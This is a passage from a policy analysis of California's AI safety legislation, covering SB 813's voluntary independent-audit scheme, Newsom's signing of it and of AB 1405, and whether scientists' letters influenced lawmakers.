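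They still praised SB 813 as "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". That is difficult to reconcile with the August letter, in which compulsory safety plans and testing were the least that a responsible state could require. Companies were free to ignore SB 813's scheme, so it did not meet that standard.

Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that some opponents of the previous year's wider bill were backing the milder SB 813. However, the California Chamber of Commerce and Chamber of Progress, two critics of SB 1047, also opposed SB 813, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California.

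The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Hinton and Bengio at length in April 2024, but Senate staff did not name them in the analysis for a January 2026 floor vote. That analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), recorded support from Fathom and "21 individuals". These are probably the people who signed the letter, which also had 21 signatories.

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the Senate had approved the final version by 37 votes to 0. Legislators had removed most of what made it controversial. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains these main provisions:

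- By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency has to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks.
- These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result.
- No company has to hire one in order to develop or use an AI model.
- In a lawsuit over harm, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

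GovBuddy's summary still describes a new state commission, but legislators had dropped it. They had also removed the presumption of reasonable care, the main legal benefit for companies that took part. A developer can still tell a court that it passed an audit, but the court may give this little or no weight. The state could therefore end up with a list of well-qualified auditors whom few developers choose to hire. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

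SB 813 is the clearest case of a California law that all four professors had asked for, but Senator Jerry McNerney did not credit them when Newsom signed it. In his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he credited "the governor's blue-ribbon panel on AI", whose members had recommended independent evaluation, and mentioned that week's news about dangerous AI agents.

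### Influence on the agenda

There is better evidence that scientists affected what politicians voted on than that they changed any votes. The Senate Judiciary Committee had relied on the extinction statement that Hinton and Bengio signed, and the California State Assembly's analysis of June 2024 began with an open letter by AI company staff. Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about the dangers of AI.

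Most of this evidence concerns the scientists' earlier warnings or the bill itself. The Senate had passed SB 1047 and newspapers were already covering the dispute by the time the professors wrote, so the letters did not start the debate, though they may have prolonged it.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works with lawmakers, predicted that legislators in other states would "either copy it or do something similar", according to Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Hinton and Bengio were reportedly among its supporters. Rice was right about New York, but her prediction was about the influence of the bill rather than the letters, and New York's legislators could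 have taken up the subject without reading a letter to Newsom.

More convincing evidence would be a legislator, governor or aide who changed position after reading one of the letters, or a draft changed because of one. No such case is publicly known. Anthropic's influence is easier to trace because it made specific requests, which anyone can compare with the bill's text before and after 15 August. The professors asked legislators to keep the bill's basic measures, which its author already wanted to keep, so even complete success would have left almost no evidence.
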